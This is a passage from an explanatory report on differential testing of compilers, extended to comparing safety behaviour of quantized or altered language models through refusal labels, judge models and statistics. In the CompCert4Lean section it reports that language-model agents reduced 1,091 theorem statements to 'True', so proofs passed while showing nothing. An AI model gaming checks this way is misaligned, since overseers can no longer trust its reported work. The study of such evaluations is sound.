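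Chen and colleagues recommend using all three methods, starting with cross-level comparison, then cross-compiler comparison, and finally EMI. They tested two old compilers using only Csmith programs, and could not say whether the results would hold over much longer periods, such as the eleven months of testing with Orion.

In GCC, the optimization levels -Os and -O2 revealed more bugs than -O3, and some bugs that appeared at a lower level disappeared at a higher one. Testing every level therefore finds more bugs per program but leaves time for fewer programs. Sheridan tested a C99 compiler at five levels. In *Practical Testing of a C99 Compiler Using Output Comparison*, he wrote that full optimization was the most useful setting when time was short, and that he preferred to test both minimal and maximal optimization when there was more time.

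### Equivalent programs in vector code

A more recent study, *RVISmith* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), had similar results with equivalent programs. It tested how GCC, LLVM and Alibaba's XuanTie compiler handle vector intrinsics for RISC-V, an open processor design. Vector intrinsics are built-in functions that let C programmers use vector instructions, which operate on many numbers at once. Csmith, YARPGen and the EMI tools do not generate intrinsics.

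Each RVISmith program loads numbers from memory, performs a series of operations on them and stores the results. To make equivalent programs, RVISmith keeps the operations in the same order and moves the loads and stores. One version does all the loading first and all the storing last, another puts each load and store next to its operation, and a third places them at random in valid positions. Loads and stores use separate areas of memory, so moving them cannot change the result.

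The team found 13 previously unknown bugs, seven in GCC, one in LLVM and five in XuanTie. Comparing compilers and comparing optimization levels could detect all 13. Comparing equivalent programs, with the same compiler at the same level, detected four, all crashes of the compiler or the compiled program, which a tester can notice without a comparison. This comparison detected none of the five bugs that produced wrong results.

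One of those five bugs shows why the comparison might miss them. When a program set one operation to round down and the next to round normally, GCC at -O3 left out the instruction that switches back to normal rounding. Moving the loads and stores keeps both operations in the same order, so GCC could make the same mistake in every version.

He and colleagues suggest that better ways of constructing equivalent programs might find more bugs. The five bugs that Wu and colleagues found by applying specific optimizations in the source code give this some support. RVISmith's rearranged programs were still useful as tests, as EMI's variants were in the 2016 study. For example, the LLVM bug did not appear when each load and store was next to its operation.

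### Combining individual optimizations

Testers still rely heavily on the standard optimization levels. *GapForge* (2026) describes a tester that compiles each program at -O0, -O1, -O2 and -O3 and compares the results. It found five failures in GCC 14.3.0 and seven in LLVM 19.1.0, using programs generated within a 24-hour limit. Eight of the twelve were crashes and four were miscompilations.

An optimization level is a preset selection of flags, each of which controls part of the optimizer's behavior. A programmer can also set the flags individually, so the standard levels cover only a few of the possible combinations. Fifty on/off flags can be combined in about a quadrillion ways.

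*Boosting Compiler Testing via Compiler Optimization Exploration* (Chen and Suo, 2022) compared the standard optimization levels with a wider range of flag combinations. The other combinations exposed every bug that the standard levels did, and 83.54% of all the bugs found appeared only under those combinations. Some flags made a bug more likely to appear and others suppressed it. For instance, one optimization may remove the code that a faulty one would have changed.

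Each additional combination requires another build, so a tester should not try as many as possible. Chen and Suo's tool, COTest, uses machine learning to predict which combinations are most likely to trigger a bug in a given program, and runs the program only with those. It found 17 previously unknown bugs, of which developers have confirmed or fixed 11.

*CombCT Compiler Testing via Combinatorial Testing* (2026) applies combinatorial testing, an established way of covering many settings with few tests, to sequences of optimizations. The tests typically include every combination of values for any two settings, but not every combination of all the settings. For example, three on/off flags have eight combinations, but four are enough to cover every pair: all off, and each of the three combinations with exactly two flags on. CombCT found 14 new bugs in GCC and LLVM, and developers have confirmed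 or fixed 13.

Flags normally apply to a whole program. *Unveiling Compiler Faults via Attribute-Guided Compilation Space Exploration* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents ATLAS, a tool that inserts attributes, which are instructions to the compiler about a single function or variable, such as to always inline a particular function. ATLAS does systematically what Orion's developers did by hand when they added `inline` to a function and reproduced an LLVM bug. It found 73 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 58 of which developers have confirmed or fixed.

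### Comparing an old version with a new one

The 2016 study did not include cross-version comparison as a method, although the team used it to count bugs. The main limit of cross-version comparison is that it detects only faults that appeared or disappeared between the two versions. In the RVISmith experiments, many programs gave different results at -O0 and -O3 when compiled with LLVM 17 or 18, but not with LLVM 19 or 20. Comparing LLVM 18 with LLVM 19 at -O3 should reveal the problem, but comparing LLVM 17 with LLVM 18 might not, because both were faulty.

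Comparing versions of a compiler also helps when the tester does not know whether a program is legal. The tool in *Finding Compiler Bugs through Cross-Language Code Generator and Differential Testing* mutates programs that mix languages. A mutated program may break the languages' rules, so a compiler may be right to reject it. The researchers need to check a program against those rules only when two versions of the compiler disagree about accepting it.

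### GCC as the reference for a new compiler

When one compiler is far more reliable than the other, the tester does not need a vote. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, relied on this in an experiment he described in February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He reports that 16 copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor.

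The copies worked well in parallel on test suites, where each could take a different failing test. But the Linux kernel was effectively a single test, so every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes.

Carlini built most of the kernel's files with GCC, which he treated as correct, and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, those randomly chosen files were not the problem. If it failed, the test program rebuilt some of them with GCC to narrow down the cause. For example, halving a selection of 100 files each time would find a single mistranslated file in about seven more builds. Since each copy of Claude had a different selection, the copies could work on different bugs.

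The 2016 study used ICC to decide which of two outputs was right, whereas Carlini's test program used GCC to find which files were responsible for a failure. The program checked whether a kernel built partly with each compiler worked, and did not compare the outputs of two complete builds. This requires the two compilers to follow the same conventions on matters such as how functions pass arguments, or their files would not work together.

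Halving the selection can fail if two files cause a problem only when Claude's compiler builds both. If the files end up in different halves, each half works. To find such pairs, Carlini used delta debugging on the list of files built with Claude's compiler.

This method finds only the bugs that stop the kernel from working. The finished compiler also passed 99% of most compiler test suites, and Chris Lattner, who worked on LLVM and Clang, was generally impressed by it, according to Willison (2026). It did worse on random programs. *claude c compiler* (Regehr, 2026) cites a GitHub report in which the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Its Csmith failure rate was about 14%, compared with 7.5% for the worst LLVM release that Yang and colleagues tested with Csmith, although the two tests may have used different settings.

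## What do these comparisons miss, and do the bugs they find matter?

Differential testing misses a bug if every compiled version gives the same wrong answer. How often this happens depends on how similar the compilers' mistakes are, which researchers have studied for ordinary software since the 1980s.

### Shared mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority output. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, dates the idea to 1978. The cost of writing extra versions largely confined the technique to safety-critical systems, but language models have made them cheap, and people have started experimenting with it again.

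The vote works best if the versions fail independently. Suppose two versions each fail on one input in 1,000. Both fail on about one input in a million if their failures are independent, but on one in 1,000 if they fail on the same inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and each version ran on a million test inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but several failed on the same input much more often than expected. In a passage that Ganssle quotes on his blog, Knight and Leveson reject independence at the 99% confidence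 level, though only for the program they used.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had examined only one aspect of the method, whether versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

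Yang and colleagues cite Knight and Leveson's result but found no sign of the same problem in C compilers. They never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program, and the vote among compilers always had a clear winner. They would have noticed a wrong majority, because they checked failures by hand before reporting them.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Knight and Leveson counted inputs on which several versions failed, whether or not the wrong answers matched. Differential testing misses a bug only if the wrong answers are the same. Csmith's programs print a checksum, so two compilers that mistranslate a program in different ways will almost certainly print different numbers. If a program can only print yes or no, any two compilers that get it wrong will print the same answer, and comparing them won't reveal the bug.

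Yang and colleagues offer another explanation. They suggest that most compiler bugs are in code that works on the intermediate representation (IR), the internal form a compiler translates a program into before optimizing it. Compilers have very different IRs, so their developers write different code and make different mistakes.

The team's own bug counts fit this. Of the 66 GCC bugs they could assign to a part of the compiler, none were in the front end (which reads the C code), 49 were in the middle end, and 17 were in the back end (which produces machine instructions). For LLVM, 10 were in the front end, 75 in the middle end and 74 in the back end.

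Different compilers have made the same kind of mistake. An LLVM safety check treated signed constants as unsigned, a version of GCC treated an `unsigned char` as signed when it inlined a function, and CompCert compared a signed number as if it were unsigned. But each mistake was in code specific to that compiler, so a program that triggers one is unlikely to trigger the others, which supports the team's explanation.

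But their evidence covers only the programs that Csmith generates. Its designers aimed it at the middle end, where their explanation predicts the least overlap, and they say it is poor at finding places where a compiler departs from the C standard. Several teams could misread the same unclear sentence of the standard in the same way. If most teams did, the correct compiler would be outvoted and judged faulty.

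Compilers can also share code. The team's list of LLVM bugs includes four crashes in a file that converts GCC's IR into LLVM's, so some LLVM builds of the time probably used GCC's front end. A mistake in that front end could have affected both compilers.

CompCert and its Lean translation are much more closely related. *CompCert4Lean* translates the compiler function by function from Rocq, another language for writing programs together with proofs. Both compilers use the same C parser, assembly printer and assembler, and the paper points out that comparing the two cannot reveal a defect in those parts. In 362 of the 22,062 tests, the two compilers agreed with each other but not with an outside reference, which was GCC or Clang in 306 cases. Some of these differences may have harmless causes, but comparing only the two compilers would have missed them all.

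### What the test programs leave out

A compiler isn't a reliable reference even with its optimizer turned off (-O0). About 5% of the bugs that Csmith found in GCC and 9% of those it found in LLVM occurred at that setting.

A simpler compiler isn't necessarily a better reference either. Yang and colleagues also tested TCC, a small compiler that doesn't optimize across statements, and found it much buggier than GCC and LLVM. They attribute this to GCC and LLVM being more heavily used.

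A comparison also can't find bugs in features that the test programs never use. Csmith's first version left out floating-point numbers, recursion and other features. Csmith also doesn't generate variadic functions, which take a varying number of arguments, as `printf` does. It generates only legal C, so its programs don't test whether a compiler rejects illegal ones.

Drawing test programs from many sources helps but still leaves gaps. The CompCert4Lean tests came from 18 campaigns and included programs from Csmith and YARPGen, EMI variants, the test suites of GCC, LLVM and CompCert, and handwritten cases. They rarely used function pointers, variadic functions or `switch` statements large enough for the compiler to turn into a jump table.

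Ordinary test suites use more features of C than random programs do, but they give the optimizer less to do. CompCert's inlining pass changed 67% of all the test programs but only 28% of those that did not come from a random generator. For the pass that removes dead code, the figures were 89% and 65%.

Some faults appear only when a program combines code from two compilers. In 35 tests, CompCert4Lean and the original CompCert gave different outputs because the program passed a struct to a function that GCC had compiled. Both versions of CompCert pass structs differently from GCC, so the function read from the wrong place and got whatever was there. When one compiler built both the caller and the function, the programs gave the same output under CompCert, CompCert4Lean, GCC and Clang. This incompatibility is a documented limit of CompCert. The usual comparison would miss an undocumented one,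 because testers normally build each whole program with a single compiler.

### Correct output from slow code

A compiler can produce a program that prints the right answer but runs more slowly than it should. Comparing running times can reveal this even though the outputs match. In *The Unseen Delta*, Liu, Wang and Wang (2026) compiled 54 benchmark programs with GCC 15.1.0 and Clang 20.1.0 at -O3. They ran each build ten times and kept the fastest run, to limit the effect of other activity on the machine.

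For 27 of the programs, the running times differed by more than 5%, and for 16 of those by more than 10%. GCC produced the faster build for 13 of the 27 programs and Clang for 14. The largest gap was in a program that simulates heat diffusion, where GCC's build needed 80.8% fewer processor cycles than Clang's.

The C standard does not specify how fast compiled code must run, so a slower build is not wrong in the way that a miscompilation is. But a faster build from another compiler proves that a better translation exists, which makes that compiler a useful reference. Instruction counts are not a safe substitute for measured time. On the benchmark linpack, GCC's build executed 16.8% more instructions than Clang's but needed 13.3% fewer cycles, because the processor could execute more instructions at once.

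### Correct output without the security check

An optimizer can also remove a security check without changing any output that the C standard specifies, as GCC does when it deletes an overflow check. Testers who look for miscompilations avoid undefined behavior, so they will not find the deleted check. Comparing different compilers may not find it either, because they can all make the same optimization. Yang and colleagues noted in 2011 that GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler all evaluated `(x+1)>x` as true.

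Oh and Kim (2026), in *Detecting Compiler-Introduced Security Bugs via IR Mutation and Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, look for such deletions with a tool called CISBFuzz. Like CompDiff, it compares differently optimized builds of programs that may have undefined behavior, but it alters the programs first. It proceeds as follows:

1. Take a program that contains a security-sensitive check and translate it into LLVM's IR.
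2. Make a random change, such as replacing a value, swapping an arithmetic operator or altering the width of a number.
3. Build the result at -O0 and run it on 0, 1, −1, `INT_MAX` and `INT_MIN`. Discard it if it crashes or runs too long.
4. Build it at -O2 as well, and run a fuzzer for an hour to look for inputs on which the two builds differ.

The researchers made 340 altered versions of 34 programs, of which 110 failed step 3. The other 230 yielded 23 cases in which an optimized build behaved differently. Nineteen appeared in a single run, and finding the other four required the fuzzer.

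LLVM's developers closed all 23 reports because they regarded the behavior as intended. The case Oh and Kim describe in detail supports the developers' position. The original program printed "ok" if `a + 10 > a`. CISBFuzz replaced the first `a` with `undef`, LLVM's marker for a value the program never set. The optimizer may assume `undef` has any value, so it treated the condition as false and deleted the message.

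Here the random change created the undefined value, and the compiler only exploited it. Oh and Kim acknowledge that a C front end might never produce such code, but argue that the optimizer should handle all valid IR safely because other languages and tools use it too. The 23 cases show that LLVM will delete a check without warning when it depends on an undefined value, but not that 23 such holes exist in real programs. The researchers' proposal that compilers should warn about such deletions, or replace the undefined value with a fixed one, doesn't depend on that number.

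### How well does a comparison detect planted faults?

A tester who sees no disagreements needs to know whether the comparison would have revealed a fault. The CompCert4Lean developers checked this by planting faults in their compiler.

The developers had also compared the programs in RTL, the IR that CompCert's optimizer works on. They printed the whole RTL program after each of nine stages in both compilers, and it was identical after every stage for all 18,807 programs they could compare at -O2. This is a much stricter test than comparing output, because a translated pass that misses some optimizations still produces programs that print the right answer.

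The developers then altered one pass at a time and ran the altered compiler on 180 programs.

| Pass | Planted fault | Programs that revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into RTL | Chooses some branches differently | 55 |
| Inlining | Misjudges which functions have only one call | 70 |
| Renumbering | Numbers instructions in a different order | 179 |
| Constant propagation | No longer simplifies conditions | 27 |
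| Removal of repeated calculations | Forgets all earlier reads after any write to memory | 39 |
| Removal of dead code | Keeps unnecessary writes to memory | 43 |
| Removal of unused definitions | Keeps all definitions | 72 |

The comparison detected every fault, always at the stage where the developers had planted it. The one program that didn't reveal the renumbering fault ran out of time. The detection rate per program was much lower. Each program had a 15% chance of revealing the constant propagation fault, so 20 programs chosen at random would all miss it about 4% of the time. Csmith programs accounted for most of the detections.

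These results don't show how often comparing output detects a miscompilation. The developers did not have to change any proofs when they planted the faults, which suggests that the altered compilers were still correct and only optimized differently. If so, comparing output would have missed all seven faults. The stricter comparison, however, requires two compilers with the same internal stages, and those of GCC and LLVM differ.

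In another test, the developers changed floating-point constants by the smallest possible amount. The comparison detected the change in every program it affected, but it affected only 14 of 180. The other 166 presumably contained no such constants.

### Testing and proof

The main alternative to testing is to prove that the compiler is correct. CompCert comes with a proof that if it successfully compiles a program with no undefined behavior, the assembly code behaves only in ways the source program allows. A computer checks every step of the proof.

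The proof covers the stretch from a processed form of the C program to an internal form of the assembly code. It leaves out parsing at the start, and printing, assembling and linking at the end. Csmith found its CompCert miscompilations outside this stretch, or in assumptions on which the proof rested. This function exposed the first one:

```c
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

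The expression `1 && x` is an `int` equal to 0 or 1, so −1 is always smaller and the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC returned 0, apparently because it compared the numbers as unsigned integers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. Yang and colleagues found five similar bugs in the unproved front end. Partly because of their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's integer conversions.

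Two other bugs involved an instruction that reserves memory for a function. It stores the amount in a 16-bit field, which can go down to −32,768, but CompCert produced −44,432. The formal description of the processor did not include this limit, so the proof was valid for a processor without it. The assembler caught the mistake.

By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had spent about six CPU-years testing the development version of CompCert and could no longer find any miscompilations. This was true of no other compiler they tested. They also found none of the middle-end bugs they had seen in every other compiler. This is good evidence that the proof prevents the faults it is meant to prevent.

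However, CompCert supports less of C than GCC does, and in the CompCert4Lean developers' measurements, programs built with GCC 15.2.0 took about 20% less time to run than those built with CompCert.

A proof is also only as good as the statement it proves. Language-model agents did most of the translation of CompCert into Lean, and the first review found that they had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove and shows nothing about the compiler. The code had built without errors, so only a comparison with the original statements exposed the problem.

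In 2011 Yang and colleagues considered verification a heavy burden, partly because few compiler developers had the skills for it. The first version of CompCert took about three person-years. CompCert4Lean's main developer, directing many agents in parallel, finished the translation in about six weeks and made only three technical suggestions in 1,071 messages. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra then spent 24 hours of working time improving the compiler and added three optimizations with proofs. Programs in one benchmark set ran in 11.7% less time than with the original CompCert, though compiling a program took about twice as long. The developers ran only one such attempt per model in each language, but the results suggest that the shortage of skilled people matters less than it did.

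### Checking one translation at a time

Translation validation is a compromise between testing a compiler and proving it correct. A separate program checks each translation as the compiler makes it, without a proof that the compiler is always right. CompCert does this for register allocation, the step that decides which values to keep in the processor's small set of fast storage locations. The code that makes this decision is unproven, but the compiler accepts its result only if the result passes a proven checker.

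Alive2 applies the idea to LLVM's optimizations. It compares the IR before and after an optimization and looks for an input on which the new version does something the old version did not allow. For example, when LLVM wrongly dropped the first half of "x equals 0, or x is less than −3", a checker of this kind would have found the counterexample x = 0. A Csmith program would reveal the same bug only if it contained this comparison with suitable constants, reached it when `x` was 0, and let the wrong result affect the checksum.

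Oh and Kim write that Alive2 gives strong guarantees but takes too much computation for large testing campaigns. It also checks loops only up to a limited number of repetitions, so it can miss bugs that need more.

Alive2 checks the optimizer against the rules of the IR, which permit anything after undefined behavior. It therefore accepts an optimization that deletes an overflow check, for the same reason that LLVM's developers close the bug report. CompCert's proof has the same exception, so neither method would detect the security holes that CISBFuzz looks for.

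Differential testing and translation validation both compare two versions of a program, but differential testing compares them only on the inputs the tester runs. Yang and colleagues suggested that if tools could prove large machine-code programs equivalent, nobody would need verified compilers, because a tester could prove one compiler's output equivalent to another's. They did not expect such tools to handle programs of several megabytes soon.

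### Do the bugs matter?

Random programs look nothing like the code people write, so a compiler bug that only they trigger may never affect anyone. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) write that talks on compiler fuzzing (testing compilers with random or randomly altered programs) often lead to questions about whether the bugs matter. Their study, *Compiler Fuzzing*, was the first to measure the effect of miscompilation bugs on real software.

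The researchers chose 45 bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. Four fuzzing tools had found 27 of these, 10 came from human-written code, and a formal verification tool had found 8. According to *How useful are automatically generated compiler tests* (2020), another Shape of Code post, the researchers added warnings to the fixed code in the compiler. One warning appeared when the compiler reached the fixed code, and another when the old version might have gone wrong. They then built 309 packages from the Linux distribution Debian, totaling about 10 million lines of C and C++.

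Marcozzi and colleagues measured the effect of each bug in three steps. They first recorded whether it seemed to occur while the compiler built a package, then how much it changed the assembly code. Finally, they ran the packages' own test suites and searched by hand for inputs that would make the faulty and correct builds behave differently.

Almost half of the 27 bugs found by fuzzers changed the compiled code of at least one package, usually only a very small part of it. Across all the affected packages, these changes caused two test failures. The other 18 bugs changed the code less often and caused one failure. The researchers examined a selection of the changes by hand and found that each either had no effect on what the program did or would affect it only in very specific circumstances.

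These results suggest that a typical miscompilation bug does little harm to ordinary software. They don't suggest that fuzzers find less important bugs than people do. The bugs from human-written code had by definition affected at least one real program, but they did no more damage to the Debian packages than the bugs found by fuzzers did.

The study probably understates the harm somewhat. Developers write test suites to find mistakes in their own code, so a suite may never run the few instructions that a compiler bug has changed. Debian's packages are also established, and their developers have had time to notice bad builds and work around them. Programmers writing new code for an unusual processor have not had that time, and Yang and colleagues found miscompilations in several compilers that people use for safety-critical embedded systems.

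There is also direct evidence that programmers run into these bugs. Yang and colleagues counted eight miscompilation reports from other people that developers had marked as duplicates of the team's own, four for GCC and four for LLVM. Eight is few beside the 95 miscompilation bugs the team had reported in the two compilers, but the count includes only reports that developers explicitly labeled as duplicates. The team also points out that developers fixed almost all the bugs it reported, although this shows only that the developers considered them worth fixing.

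For missed optimizations, the source of the test program seems to make more difference. Liu and colleagues used a processor simulator and their own judgment to estimate the effect of 34 such defects from earlier research. They rated 6 of the 7 defects from real programs as having a high impact on speed, but only 5 of the 27 from synthetic programs. The sample is small, and the simulator ignores memory delays. But slow code noticeably delays a program only if the program runs it often, and a random program doesn't show which code real programs run often.

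## What counts as a reference and as a difference when the program is a language model?

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the text so far and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model then uses those scores to pick the next token.

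Many people use an altered version of a model instead of the one its developer tested. They may quantize the model (store its weights in fewer bits, which rounds them), fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), or put their own instructions in front of every prompt. In a comparison, the original is the reference model and the altered version is the variant model.

Compiler comparisons avoid false alarms because the compilers are deterministic, share a specification and receive valid input. Language models fail to fully meet any of these conditions.

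### No specification fixes the reply

The C standard allows only one output for a well-made test program, while thousands of different answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" would be acceptable. Some developers publish behavior specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but these describe which kinds of reply are acceptable without prescribing the wording.

When two models refuse a request in different words, the difference does not matter for safety, so the tester labels each reply, for example as "complied" or "refused", and compares the labels. A two-valued label discards nearly everything about the reply, while Csmith's checksum changes with almost any error.

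### Identical requests, different text

The software usually picks each token at random, giving higher-scoring tokens a better chance. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

A language model often gives different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The first 102 tokens were the same in all of them. Starting at the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

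A language model can respond differently to the same prompt because of how the server groups requests. The server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the batch size affects how the graphics chip (GPU) divides up long sums. The same numbers then get added in a different order, which can change the rounding, as it does in C programs. If two tokens are nearly tied, the change in rounding can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

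The same prompt can get different replies because the results can depend on what other people are sending to the server at that moment, which a user can't control. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server produces exactly the same results. Thinking Machines Lab found that the calculations behind a reply hardly ever depend on the unpredictable order in which parallel processor cores finish, although that is a common explanation for the variation.

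When the company replaced the GPU routines with ones that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short replies in a separate test with a smaller model. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the open-source server software SGLang now offers deterministic replies based on this work.

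*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of GPUs can also change a model's replies. The effect is strongest in models that reason at length before answering, because a small rounding difference early on can change the reasoning that follows and the answer.

A tester who compared exact text would get false alarms on most prompts. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with copies stored in 8 bits per weight instead of 16. The copies assigned almost the same probabilities to a set of reference texts as the originals did. Yet only 8%, 35% and 7% of the three copies' replies matched the originals' replies token for token.

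Labels are more stable than text, but they change too. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same label every time. Even at temperature 0, the label varied across the five seeds for 5% to 12% of requests. These figures include every request whose label changed at any point in a series of runs, so they would be lower if only two runs were compared.

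For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the label from repeated runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0. Larsen therefore recommends one reply per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at high ones.

### A reference shows change, not safety

Suppose a reference model carries out 60 of 500 harmful requests and the variant carries out the same 60. The comparison shows no difference, but both models are unsafe on those 60 requests. McKeeman's comparison of an old compiler with a new one likewise could not detect errors that both compilers made in the same way.

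This limit is more serious for language models because a variant starts as a copy of its reference. Two compilers written by separate teams may make different mistakes, but a quantized model inherits nearly all of the original's behavior, including any weakness to a particular jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals). A tester should therefore report each model's rate of harmful replies as well as the difference between the two rates. Finding weaknesses that both models share requires a separate safety test of the reference.

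A change in the safe direction may not be an improvement either, because a variant that refuses every request would look very safe on harmful prompts. Kaya also tested harmless requests, some phrased to look like jailbreaks, to see whether models that refused more harmful requests also refused more ordinary ones.

### Shift, churn and the null comparison

The compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out. Two measures compare the reference and the variant on the same prompts:

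- The shift is the variant's rate minus the reference's rate, in percentage points.
- The churn is the share of prompts on which the two models' labels differ, in either direction.

In a hypothetical test of 500 harmful prompts, the reference model complies with 60, and the variant's label differs from the reference's on 50. The table shows two ways those 50 could divide.

| | First variant | Second variant |
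|---|---|---|
| Reference refused, variant complied | 30 | 40 |
| Reference complied, variant refused | 20 | 10 |
| Variant's compliance rate | 70 of 500 (14%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |
| Churn | 10% | 10% |
| Shift | +2 points | +6 points |
| McNemar p-value | 0.20 | 0.00002 |
| 90% interval for the shift | −0.3 to +4.3 | +3.7 to +8.3 |

The churn is the same in both cases, so it can't tell the tester which variant has become less safe. The direction of the changes can. The McNemar test uses only the prompts whose labels changed. If the alteration had no overall effect, each changed label would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 50 tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed changes did:

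p = 2 × [C(50, k) + C(50, k+1) + … + C(50, 50)] / 2⁵⁰

Here k is the larger of the two counts and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 50. By chance, a split of 30–20 or more uneven happens about one time in five, and a split of 40–10 or more uneven about once in 40,000.

A p-value of 0.20 does not show that the first variant is as safe as the reference, because a small test can easily miss a real change. To claim equivalence, the tester chooses an equivalence margin in advance, the largest shift that would not matter. Kaya used 5 points in either direction and counted two models as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the shift lay inside that margin. The first variant passes. With only 100 prompts and ten changed labels, six one way and four the other, the shift would still be 2 points, but the interval would run from about −3 to +7, and the test would have shown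 neither a change nor equivalence.

Choosing a margin means judging how much harm is acceptable. If the reference complies with 12% of requests, a margin of 5 percentage points lets the variant comply about two fifths more often, but if the reference complies with only 1%, the same margin lets the variant comply six times as often.

A tester also needs a null comparison, which measures how much the labels differ between the reference and a version whose alteration should not matter. Kaya used the 8-bit copies for this. Their labels differed from the originals' on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, but the shifts were only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero. A churn of 10%, as in the invented test, is therefore not evidence of a fault.

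An 8-bit copy is not always a safe null. In one test in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), 8-bit storage raised a model's refusal rate by 9.2 points. The rise was 10.0 points with the prompts batched in a different order, so batching did not explain it. Changing the batch order is a useful null because it does not change the weights. For another model in that study, reordering changed the labels of 7 replies at 16 bits and 50 at 8 bits.

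### The judge's errors

A person can label a few hundred replies, but large tests rely on another language model, called the judge, or on a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help". The judge is the test oracle, and unlike a C interpreter, it is often wrong.

Some of its errors do little harm to a comparison. Suppose a judge detects a share s of the replies that really comply and wrongly flags a share f of those that don't. If the true compliance rate is r, the judge measures

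f + (s − f) × r.

Suppose a judge flags a share s of unsafe responses and a share f of safe ones, and these shares are the same for both models. The measured shift in the rate of unsafe responses is then (s − f) times the true one. With s at 60% and f at 5%, a true shift of 6 percentage points appears as 3.3. The judge's errors make a real shift look smaller, but they can't create one when the models' true rates are equal.

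A difference in the rates a judge reports reliably indicates a difference between the models only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on both. Suppose both models comply with 30% of harmful requests, and the judge detects 70% of the reference's harmful replies but only 60% of the variant's. It will report compliance rates of 21% for the reference and 18% for the variant, so the variant will look safer although both comply equally often.

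A change that affects the style or length of a model's replies can also affect how often a judge mislabels them. Kaya stopped every reply after 128 tokens. The judge and a human labeler disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that were cut off, but on only 12.9% of those that ended sooner. Many of the cut-off replies began like a refusal and had just started to comply. The human counted these as harmful, while the judge tended to look for harmful content that was already written. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to one model, the judge labeled 21.1% of its replies harmful, compared with 38.3% in the human labels. A variant that wrote longer replies than its reference could therefore look safer to this judge, because more of its replies would be cut off.

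Different judges also have different standards. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), the refusal rate of one quantized model differed by 65 points depending on whether a judge model or a search for text patterns labeled its replies. Two judge models were much closer, agreeing on 89.9% of 11,470 items. They disagreed mainly because one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, was stricter about harmful content surrounded by disclaimers. If a variant started adding disclaimers to its harmful replies, the two judges could disagree about whether it had become safer.

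Human labels on a small sample can correct the judge's totals. Suppose a judge labels 100 of 1,000 replies harmful and 900 harmless, and a person checks 50 from each group. The person confirms 45 of the first 50 and finds 5 harmful replies among the other 50. The estimate is 90% of 100 plus 10% of 900, or 180 harmful replies instead of the judge's 100. Both *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* and Kaya's study use this method. Kaya checked every pair of replies that the judge had labeled differently and a random sample of the others, without knowing which model had written which reply. But Kaya did all the labeling alone, so the labels reflect one person's view of what counts as harmful.

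### The same weights on different servers

The closest equivalent of cross-compiler comparison is to run the same model weights on different software or hardware, or through different companies. Each setup is supposed to deliver the same model, so a consistent difference in behavior suggests a fault in one of them or a change that a company has not disclosed.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults of this kind. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three types of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some replies worse:

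- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour.
- A faulty configuration on Google's chips, called TPUs, occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English reply.
- A change to the code that selects tokens triggered a bug in XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's programs for TPUs.

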